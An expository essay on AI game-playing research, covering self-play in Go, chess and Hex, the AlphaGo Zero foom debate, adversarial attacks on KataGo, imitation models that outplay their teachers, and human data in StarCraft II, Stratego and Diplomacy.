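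AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, like a beginner, and by 19 hours it played with a grasp of territory and influence. It found several of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, long chase sequences that are among the first things people learn, only much later in its training.

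### AlphaZero and the cost of self-play

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the method depended on anything specific to Go. Its program, AlphaZero, used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network trained for each, and did not use the symmetry of the Go board. It passed Stockfish at chess after 4 hours of training, the champion program Elmo at shogi in under 2 hours, and AlphaGo Lee at Go after 8 hours.

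The fully trained versions then played 100-game matches. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points. It won 90 games against Elmo and lost 8, and it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but each of AlphaZero's positions took far more computation because a large neural network evaluated it.

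The training times are short mainly because DeepMind used so many chips. It generated the games on 5,000 TPUs, so the four hours AlphaZero took to pass Stockfish amount to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, estimates that the main AlphaZero run for Go took about 41 TPU-years. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years.

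KataGo, a program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, surpassed ELF using 1.4 GPU-years of computation, roughly a fiftieth of what ELF used. KataGo also started from random play and used no human games.

One of Wu's improvements was to vary the depth of search during training. Each game gives only one result for training the value estimate, so quick games are useful. But the network's move probabilities improve only if the search is deep enough to arrive at different ones. KataGo therefore searched deeply on about a quarter of the moves, trained only on those, and played the rest quickly.

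KataGo also learned to predict which player would own each point of the board at the end of the game. Comparing these predictions with the final board showed which areas it had misjudged, which the game's result alone could not. This method relies on knowing how Go is scored. Wu also found that adding Go-specific inputs, such as which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, sped up learning noticeably. Wu concluded that AlphaZero could manage without such knowledge but was "far from obsoleting" it. In these experiments, human knowledge sped up learning but wasn't necessary for superhuman play.

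By 2026 one person could do something similar for chess on a single machine. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small network from random play on eight GPUs for two and a half days (20 GPU-days). The run produced 3.25 million games and about 100 billion simulations. Braun then tested the finished program's strength in matches against Stockfish 13.

| Simulations per move | Elo |
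|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The largest search budget takes an estimated five seconds or less per move. Going from 100 to 1,000 simulations added 469 points, and the next two tenfold increases added 189 and 137. These ratings come from games against a deliberately limited Stockfish, so they are only loosely comparable with human ratings, but the highest is well above Carlsen's record of 2882. More search kept helping beyond that level, though the number of simulations needed for each extra point rose rapidly.

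### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training is worth compared with extra search. He used the AlphaZero method on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules, and its difficulty depends on the size of the board. A program called MoHex already played perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could measure how far each of his programs fell short of perfect play.

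He trained about 200 networks of various sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saving copies during training, and played the copies against each other. For each board size, he plotted the best rating any network reached with a given amount of training compute. The curves all had the same shape. Networks needed a minimum amount of compute to improve on random play. Beyond that, the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it levelled off at perfect play.

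Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. The pattern was regular enough for Jones to predict the curves for larger boards from those for smaller ones. Play improved without sudden jumps that might have come from a network discovering a key idea.

A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. He treats this as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games. The contest still illustrates how more attempts could produce steady gains without any new insight, provided that the rules pick out the best attempt.

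On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute could reduce the test-time compute needed for the same level of play by a factor of about 15. For example, if a program takes 1 million units of computation to train and 450 units per move, one trained with 10 million units would play equally well using only 30 units per move. The extra training uses 9 million units and saves 420 per move, so it reduces total compute after about 21,400 moves. More training therefore makes sense for a program that thousands of people use, but more search would take less compute for one that plays only a few games.

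Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement in play. His explanation for why the amounts were close is that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all the positions that might arise. Training can replace search only up to a point, because a program must use at least one evaluation per move.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. All these games have exact rules, and Hex on small boards has a known best result. Where Jones's curves flattened, they did so because the programs had reached perfect play.

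### The dispute over what AlphaGo Zero implied

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI system could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised components from many companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, he argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side.

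Yudkowsky wrote that people had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and that DeepMind got better results by discarding it. He added that the program was simple, with one network and no market of component suppliers behind it, and that computer Go had gone from never beating a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, without any AI system improving its own design. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system suited to self-play, but replied that people could practise in the same closed system and had still needed centuries. He argued that anyone who thought the real world would slow AI down had to assume that it contains facts that are very hard to learn even for a system that thinks extremely fast.

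Hanson answered that their dispute had been about systems as broad as the world economy. Computer science, he said, had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an admirable addition to these tools, but little evidence about what a broad system would need, because most real problems require complicated combinations of tools. He expected the best evidence to come from the complexity of the broadest and most capable systems, such as the human brain.

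Yudkowsky was right that centuries of accumulated expertise in Go gave human players no lasting advantage over AI. In his reply, Hanson does not dispute this result. But AI's success in Go depended on an exact simulator and a reliable, automatic score, and Yudkowsky's argument for extending that success to the wider world assumes that something similar is available there.

Language models later developed partly as Yudkowsky had predicted and partly as Hanson had. Developers found that a fairly simple design, scaled up with more compute, could handle a wide range of tasks, and Yudkowsky said he was surprised by how little complexity it took. But the models learned to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge Hanson had emphasised.

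### Weaknesses that self-play left behind

Go programs remained unreliable even after they surpassed the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs. It won by steering KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged, causing KataGo to suddenly lose a large group of stones.

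More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Strong human players could learn the attack and use it without a computer's help. ZME Science reported that Kellin Pelrine, an American player and one of Wang's co-authors, also used it to beat Leela Zero, another top program.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attackers trained against the repaired networks beat them too. One used a different trick to win 91% of its games against a network using a modest amount of search, though it did less well against deeper search.

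In self-play, a program rarely meets positions it would not choose to enter. KataGo's later networks had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the original run, and still had the weakness. They needed a different kind of opponent, which more self-play did not provide.

The weakness also makes it harder to call KataGo superhuman. KataGo beats every human in an ordinary game, but a strong player who knows the trick can beat it. On the strict definition, it had not passed the human knowledge frontier, because people collectively knew something about playing against it that it had not learned, although that knowledge came from a computer search.

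### Human play after AlphaGo

Human players have learned a great deal from programs like AlphaGo Zero, which learned nothing from human games. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to rate each move and checked whether anyone had played it before in the same sequence. After AlphaGo, professionals made better decisions and played more new moves, and the two changes went together.

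Using a program to measure whether people have improved gives a biased result if they are copying programs. Players do seem to be copying, since their agreement with such programs' choices rose steeply once one became publicly available in 2017. But copying a much stronger player's moves can be a real improvement, and there is better evidence that access to the programs made players improve. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment involving professional players in the Korean army, who could not use the new software during their service. Their play did not improve significantly, while that of their peers with access did.

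Novelty is harder to interpret, because a count of moves that no human had played before 2017 does not distinguish players' own ideas from those a program suggested. Either way, professionals began playing moves from outside the human record, so human knowledge of Go expanded. The same review reports that the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained the most.

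## Chess models trained on recorded games: can a student pass its teachers?

If human knowledge limits AI, a model that only imitates people should not be able to outplay them. DeepMind's control network in Go does not settle this, because it may have been stronger than the mostly amateur players it copied. Chess allows a direct test. The website Lichess publishes its users' games and ratings, so researchers can train a model only on games by players below a certain rating and then measure how well the model plays.

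### Outplaying everyone in the training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran this test with Lichess games from 2023. They trained three transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. These are modest players, since the average Lichess rating was about 1525 when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) studied the site in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*.

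The models learned to predict the next character in games written as text. They were given no board positions, rules or information about which moves were good. Zhang and colleagues rated each model over 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This put the 1000 model roughly 500 points above the best players it had learned from, which implies an expected score of about 95% against them. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the best players in its training data.

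The gains appeared only when Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses. If the model gives move $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays that move with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. The model achieved its ratings of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001.

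### Why the most popular move can beat every player

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model which copies its teachers perfectly, at a temperature of 1, cannot be better than the best of them. Suppose there are $k$ players, all equally represented in every position, and $R$ is the average quality of a player's moves. Then

$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{player}_i)$$

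Copying the mixture is like drawing a player at random for each move, so the result is only average.

Lowering the temperature can make a model play better than the players it learned from. For example, two players might each find the one good move in a position 40% of the time. Otherwise, one attacks too early and the other makes a careless capture. A model trained on both gives the good move a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%. At a temperature of 0.1, it plays the good move 90% of the time.

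The model is in effect taking a vote. If three players independently choose the right one of two moves 60% of the time, the majority is right with a probability of

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

or 64.8%. With 101 such players it is right about 98% of the time. But this depends on the players making their mistakes independently. If all three learned from the same faulty book and go wrong in the same positions, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than one player. Voting can even do harm. In a position where each player has a 60% chance of falling for the same trap, a majority of 101 players will fall for it about 98% of the time.

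To see where the gains came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the 1000 model and compared its low-temperature moves with those it would have made at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of this came from large improvements in a small number of positions, as would be expected if voting mainly removes occasional blunders. The model also played Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time at low temperature, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1.

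Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because its teachers played too much alike. In positions that came up more than 100 times, they found that people's moves varied less as the rating cap rose. This comparison leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. With only three models, it is also possible that a network of this size, playing from text alone, could not have got much beyond 1500 whatever it learned from.

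### Learning from stronger players

Other networks show a similar pattern, so the limit is less likely to have been specific to this design. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's paper introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human moves from the board position without search. Each learned from the games of players in a different 100-point rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported that every version played above its band, and compared the weakest to a "committee of 1100-rated players".

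In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) used Maia's Lichess ratings to compare its networks with the players they imitated. The weakest networks seemed to outplay their teachers, but each increase in the teachers' strength produced a much smaller increase in the network's. The strongest version, Maia 1900, was rated hundreds of points below its teachers, except in very fast games. In Go, networks trained on top players' games had not surpassed the level of a mid-ranking expert.

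A likely reason is that strong players examine variations before choosing a move, but the game record contains only the moves played. A network without search has to predict the result of that calculation. People have little time to calculate in very fast games, which would explain why Maia kept up with them there.

Jacob and colleagues added a small search of 50 simulations per move, guided by the imitation network. With some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of its games against the same network without it. Search also made the networks better at predicting human moves, by 0.2 percentage points for the weakest Maia and 1.1 points for the strongest, as one would expect if stronger players' choices depend more on looking ahead.

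*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) also added search to a newer imitation model, which searched for longer in positions where it expected a person to think for longer. The model's playing strength then differed from that of its human opponents by an average of only 49 points, and it held its own against players rated around 2500. Models that imitated strong players therefore lacked computation during play, and more recorded games of the same kind would probably have helped them less.

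An imitation model can also know more about chess than its weak play suggests. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that can imitate players of different ratings, in positions where it blundered when imitating the weakest players but found the best move when imitating the strongest. Even when it blundered, simple classifiers could detect threats and other chess concepts in its internal state with about 96% accuracy. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest skill levels from 14.4% to 82.8%. This recovered hidden skill but did not take the model past its best teachers. Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, and the retraining used moves it could already find at its highest setting.

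### Combining what different people know

Voting is only one way for a model to beat its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. To test each, they invented many facts about fictional people and places, then trained language models on paragraphs written by simulated experts who knew only some of these facts.

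Denoising is the same voting effect seen in chess. Each simulated expert knew 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, with random errors. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but did little better than a single expert at a temperature of 1. Voting worked even though most experts were wrong on most questions, because their wrong answers differed and the right answer was still the most common.

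Selection works even when people outside a field share the same misconceptions, as long as experts write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of medical ones, a doctor does the reverse, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. Even without a low sampling temperature, a model that copies this mixture will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time in both fields, while each expert averages 60%. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that all teachers are equally represented on every question. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided that enough experts mostly kept to their own subjects. Cunningham's knowledge-sharing model gains its overall advantage in the same way.

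Generalization means answering a question that no single expert could. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, neither alone can say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the separate facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model then correctly answered 34% of the questions that required facts from two experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Training on varied rewordings of the paragraphs raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%, but this turns the problem back into selection, since some expert knows the answer to each step.

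These connections, the kind Patel expected from models that had memorised so much, proved much harder to learn than the individual facts, which the model recalled almost perfectly. In preliminary tests, a larger model helped only a little. Even a correct answer in this experiment follows directly from things people already know. Abreu and colleagues' framework does not cover what they call "skill discovery", the learning of abilities that none of the sources have.

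### Grandmaster-level play without search

A better-known result seems to go much further. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million human games. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. Their network does not look ahead. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. (When several moves all looked certain to win, a program let Stockfish choose between them, because the network sometimes wandered between winning plans without finishing the game.)

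A Lichess rating of 2895 is grandmaster level, though Lichess ratings are not comparable with the official ratings that put Carlsen at 2882. Memorising positions can't explain the network's strength, because it solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data.

Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to predict evaluations made by the chess engine Stockfish. They used human games only as a source of realistic positions and ignored the moves people had chosen. Stockfish searched for 0.05 seconds on every legal move in every position, producing 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. This would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. The network's skill was therefore distilled from Stockfish's search.

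The network did not pass this teacher. Against other programs on Lichess it was rated 2299, while Stockfish with the same short searches was rated 2713. The 414-point gap implies that the network would score about 8% against Stockfish. Larger networks came closer, but with diminishing returns. In a tournament between the programs, going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size again added only 40. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a better-designed network that matched this one's strength with a thirtieth of the computation. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a student much stronger than its teacher.

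Ruoss and colleagues also compared two networks, each trained on 40 million examples from Stockfish. The one trained on Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning was about 250 points stronger than the one trained only on its preferred moves. They think this is because a move alone carries less information. It doesn't show how good the move was or how close the alternatives came. Records of human games also lack this information, since they contain only one move per position and the final result.

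### Moves that no teacher would play

Models trained on modest players gained up to about 500 rating points from voting. The gain was smaller when the teachers were stronger, and the strongest Maia was weaker than the players it copied. None of these imitation models came near the best human play, let alone exceeded it.

Lowering the temperature also suppresses unusual moves, even good ones. AlphaGo's move 37 had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. If people would have played some ordinary alternative 40% of the time, an imitation model would play that alternative 4,000 times as often as move 37 at a temperature of 1, and 16 million times as often at 0.5. In records of human moves, a rare brilliant move looks like a rare blunder, so lowering the temperature suppresses both. AlphaGo needed its search to find move 37. Zhang and colleagues say their own result is no evidence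 that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

Voting among AI models has the same problem. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the combined forecasts of several language models were more accurate than those of any one model, because the models made different errors. But the combined forecasts were less accurate than a prediction market and could not make up for the models' lack of current information. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) collected 16 answers from a model to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was often not among the 16. Having the model reason further rarely changed the result, whereas writing and running a program corrected more errors than it introduced.

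A model trained on fixed records may still be able to surpass the people who made them. It could correct its astronomy using the planetary positions in Brahe's journal, and it could in principle learn from the results of chess games which moves tend to win. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers labelled recorded behaviour with its score, then asked the model for a higher score than any in the data. The model sometimes did better than the best example. But it had been given scores showing how well each attempt went, which plain imitation does not provide.

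In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one network design on human games and, separately, on games an engine had played against itself. The version trained on human games predicted people's moves correctly 57.1% of the time, a record. The version trained on the engine's games learned to predict the engine's search results, and it made the already superhuman Leela Chess Zero more than 100 rating points stronger.

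## StarCraft II and Diplomacy: games where human data still mattered

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but the best StarCraft II and Diplomacy agents of 2019 to 2022 relied on records of human play. This was true even though both games have clear rules and winners, and developers applied plenty of computing power to them. The StarCraft II agent learned strategies from human games that random play would almost never find. Diplomacy has seven players, and agents learned from human games how the others were likely to behave.

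### Finding a strategy in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Players see only what is near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe DeepMind's StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of moves, and at each step AlphaStar chooses among roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions.

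Even random moves in Go lead to a final score, so AlphaGo Zero got useful feedback from its first games. A StarCraft strategy needs a long series of correct choices before it does anything useful. If an opening required 20 particular choices in order, and random play had a one-in-ten chance of making each, the opening would appear on average once in $10^{20}$ games. Improving in small steps doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft it can't yet use. Training then steers it away from aircraft before it learns what they are good for.

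DeepMind therefore began by training AlphaStar to imitate people, first on 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, then on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200 on StarCraft's own Elo-like scale. The resulting agents had an average rating of 3,699, which put them above 84% of ranked players but about 2,500 points below the players in the second set of games. The strongest Maia network in chess also played well below the best players it learned from.

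DeepMind then trained AlphaStar with a modified form of self-play. Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving when strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To avoid this, DeepMind set up a league in which the main agents also played against old copies of themselves and against "exploiters", agents that trained to find weaknesses in the others. Twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPU chips each, or about 46 TPU-years in total. The final agents reached ratings between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three factions they played. That put AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server, but it was not superhuman, since up to 180 people still ranked higher.

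Human games also shaped the self-play stage. Training penalized AlphaStar when its choices drifted from the imitation agent's, and in some games rewarded it for following a build order (the sequence of buildings and units) from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed, in shorter training runs on one map. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0.

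| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without self-play | 936 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which scored 418. Self-play added only 84 points to imitation until DeepMind included the penalty, which added another 380. Starting from human play was evidently not enough, because the agent lost the variety of human strategies unless something kept them in use. But these runs lasted only a few days at the speed of the full system. They show that human games greatly reduced the exploration needed, but not whether a much longer run or a better method could have managed without them.

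### Strategy games without human records

Later work on other games suggests that a better method can remove the need for human data. OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, used no human games, although its developers wrote detailed rewards to guide it towards good play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained without human games or detailed rewards. Generals.io is a simpler real-time strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden grid and try to capture the enemy's base. Straka and Schmid's earlier agent, described in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), learned first from expert replays and then from rewards for holding more land and a larger army.

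The new agent started from random play and learned only from wins and losses. A random player rarely finds the enemy base on a full-size map, so Straka and colleagues began with bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent topped the public rankings for ten consecutive weeks and beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18.

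Agents trained with the handwritten rewards led those trained without them by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48. More computation was gradually making up for the missing guidance, though nobody has shown that the gap closes completely. People also still came up with the idea of starting with nearby bases, and Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft II.

Stratego is harder in one respect, because each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. DeepMind had spent heavily on a Stratego program that did not reach the level of the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which used no human games and beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its main training run took a week on 16 GPUs, and the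 compute cost about a five-hundredth as much as DeepMind's. DeepMind's program had been limited more by its training method than by a lack of compute or human data.

Part of that method resembles AlphaStar's penalty, except that Ataraxos is penalized for departing from random legal moves instead of human ones. The penalty starts strong and weakens over training, while each update to the network also gets smaller. This damps the cycles that self-play tends to fall into when players hide information. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the penalty too fast, the agent improved quickly, then settled on too few options and had little capacity left to learn. During a match, a second network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, and Ataraxos plays out about 1,000 short continuations before each move.

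Nobody has published a similar result for StarCraft II, but language models can now write programs that play it. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents the game's interface and an empty file, and let them experiment. Three programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each played 16 games against the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats, and won 16, 5 and 12 of them. None of the programs played professionals, so their results can't be compared with AlphaStar's. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), GPT-6 Astra had an hour to write each program for the older StarCraft: Brood War, and its programs won only 7% of games against three of the best human-written ones.

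These models may well have read about StarCraft strategy, so they may have had human knowledge even without replays. Huang and Xiao had a useful check, a dungeon game that its creator had never published. GPT-6 Astra's programs won 98% of test games after the model had experimented with the game, while models that had to write a program in one go, without playing, averaged 27% at best, so most of that performance came from trying things out.

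### Why two players are different from seven

Chess, Go, Stratego and StarCraft II matches are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the players use strategies $x$ and $y$, which may involve chance, and $u(x,y)$ is the first player's expected gain. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y)$$

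The left side is the most the first player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent, and the right side is the lowest value to which the second player can limit the first. Because they are equal, each player has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees this value against anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. Self-play can look for such a strategy without data on how people play. It may also find tactics people have missed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of the poker program Libratus, which beat champions in 2017 using aggressive bets larger than the pot that were not then part of top-level play.

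With more than two players, the guarantee disappears. In a Nash equilibrium, no player $i$ can gain by changing strategy alone:

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every alternative } \pi_i'$$

Here $V_i$ is the player's expected score, $\pi_i$ the player's strategy and $\pi_{-i}$ everyone else's. The condition protects a player only while the others keep to the same equilibrium. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who has mastered one is a danger on roads that use the other, and more practice at home makes the problem worse.

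Diplomacy is full of such conventions. Seven players control the great powers of Europe on a map with 34 supply centres, and 18 centres win the game. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. An attack often needs another player's support, and a supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. If two allies could attack either of two provinces, both choices may be equilibria, but an agent that always picks the first will fail beside people who always pick the second. The players' scores add up to a constant, so the game is zero-sum overall, but two of them can still gain together at the expense of a third. (Having more than two players is not fatal by itself. Self-play produced superhuman six-player poker, where cooperation matters much less.)

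### Learning Diplomacy from scratch

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Meta tested both sides of this theory in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). Their agent, DORA, learned entirely through self-play to play "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't talk. A player may have more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders in a turn, and in one position described in the paper, random sampling had about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the crucial one. DORA instead started with orders that already looked good and changed those of a few neighbouring units at a time. This added about 100 Elo points compared with training without the extra search, while sampling orders completely at random added only about 30.

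In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. So it had solved the exploration problem without human data. (Its strategy was still some way from a true equilibrium, since an opponent that trained specifically against it won 90% of games.)

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues tested one agent against six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents would score a seventh, or 14.3%. The researchers compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games, and with an agent that started from human play and improved through self-play.

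| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human start plus self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start plus self-play | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did terribly among six DORAs, though it should have done well if DORA were simply weak. Even two DORAs that differed only in their random starting point could not play well together, as one would expect if each run had settled on its own conventions. Learning from human games first brought an agent close to the conventions of human-like players, and self-play then made it much stronger in games with them.

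### Diplodocus and the penalty for unusual play

Starting from human play has a weakness, though, because further self-play can lead an agent away from it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the human record in use throughout training. They first trained an imitation model, which gives each action $a$ a probability $\tau_i(a)$ of being a human's choice. Their agent, Diplodocus, then planned as if each player were maximising

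$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda \sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

The first term is the expected score. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the player chooses actions exactly as often as the imitation model predicts and grows as the two diverge. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. If $Q(a)$ is the expected score after action $a$, the best compromise is to choose each action with a probability proportional to

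$$\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose a familiar action 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, but the rare one raises the expected score by 0.05. A player would choose the rare action about 15% of the time with $\lambda$ at 0.1, and 94% of the time with $\lambda$ at 0.01. The lower $\lambda$ is, the more readily a player departs from habit for a modest gain.

Diplodocus modeled the players as having a range of values, from 0.1 down to 0.0001. After the first turn, it chose its own orders using the lowest value, which left it almost free to play whatever worked best. The human data therefore served mainly to predict the other players and did not limit Diplodocus to human skill, as they would a pure imitator.

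Meta ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six anonymous humans and one AI agent. Two versions of Diplodocus came first and third by Elo among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd, with 13%. The margins of error were about four percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than that, and DORA's failure to match even good human players agrees with the earlier experiments. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version as the one they would most like to work with.

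### What compute can replace

AlphaStar and Diplodocus were both penalized for straying from human play, but for largely different reasons. AlphaStar's penalty mainly helped it find useful strategies, though Vinyals and colleagues also hoped it would prepare the agent for human opponents. Compute and better training can serve that main purpose instead, as they did for DORA, Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent in their own games. The same approach may eventually work in StarCraft II.

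Diplodocus needed a model of how people play. Diplomacy's rules determine the score of a finished game, but simulating a game also requires a model of the other six players, whose habits can't be worked out from the rules. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that even infinite compute would not be enough. Language is their clearest example, since agents that invented a way to communicate through self-play would almost certainly not invent English. An agent could learn human conventions by playing with people instead of studying old games, but it would still be learning from human data.

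Cicero, Meta's 2022 agent for full Diplomacy, had to negotiate in English and trained extensively on human games and messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests general language models on the full game. These models don't need a special dataset of Diplomacy messages to negotiate, because they have already learned English and many human expectations from ordinary text.

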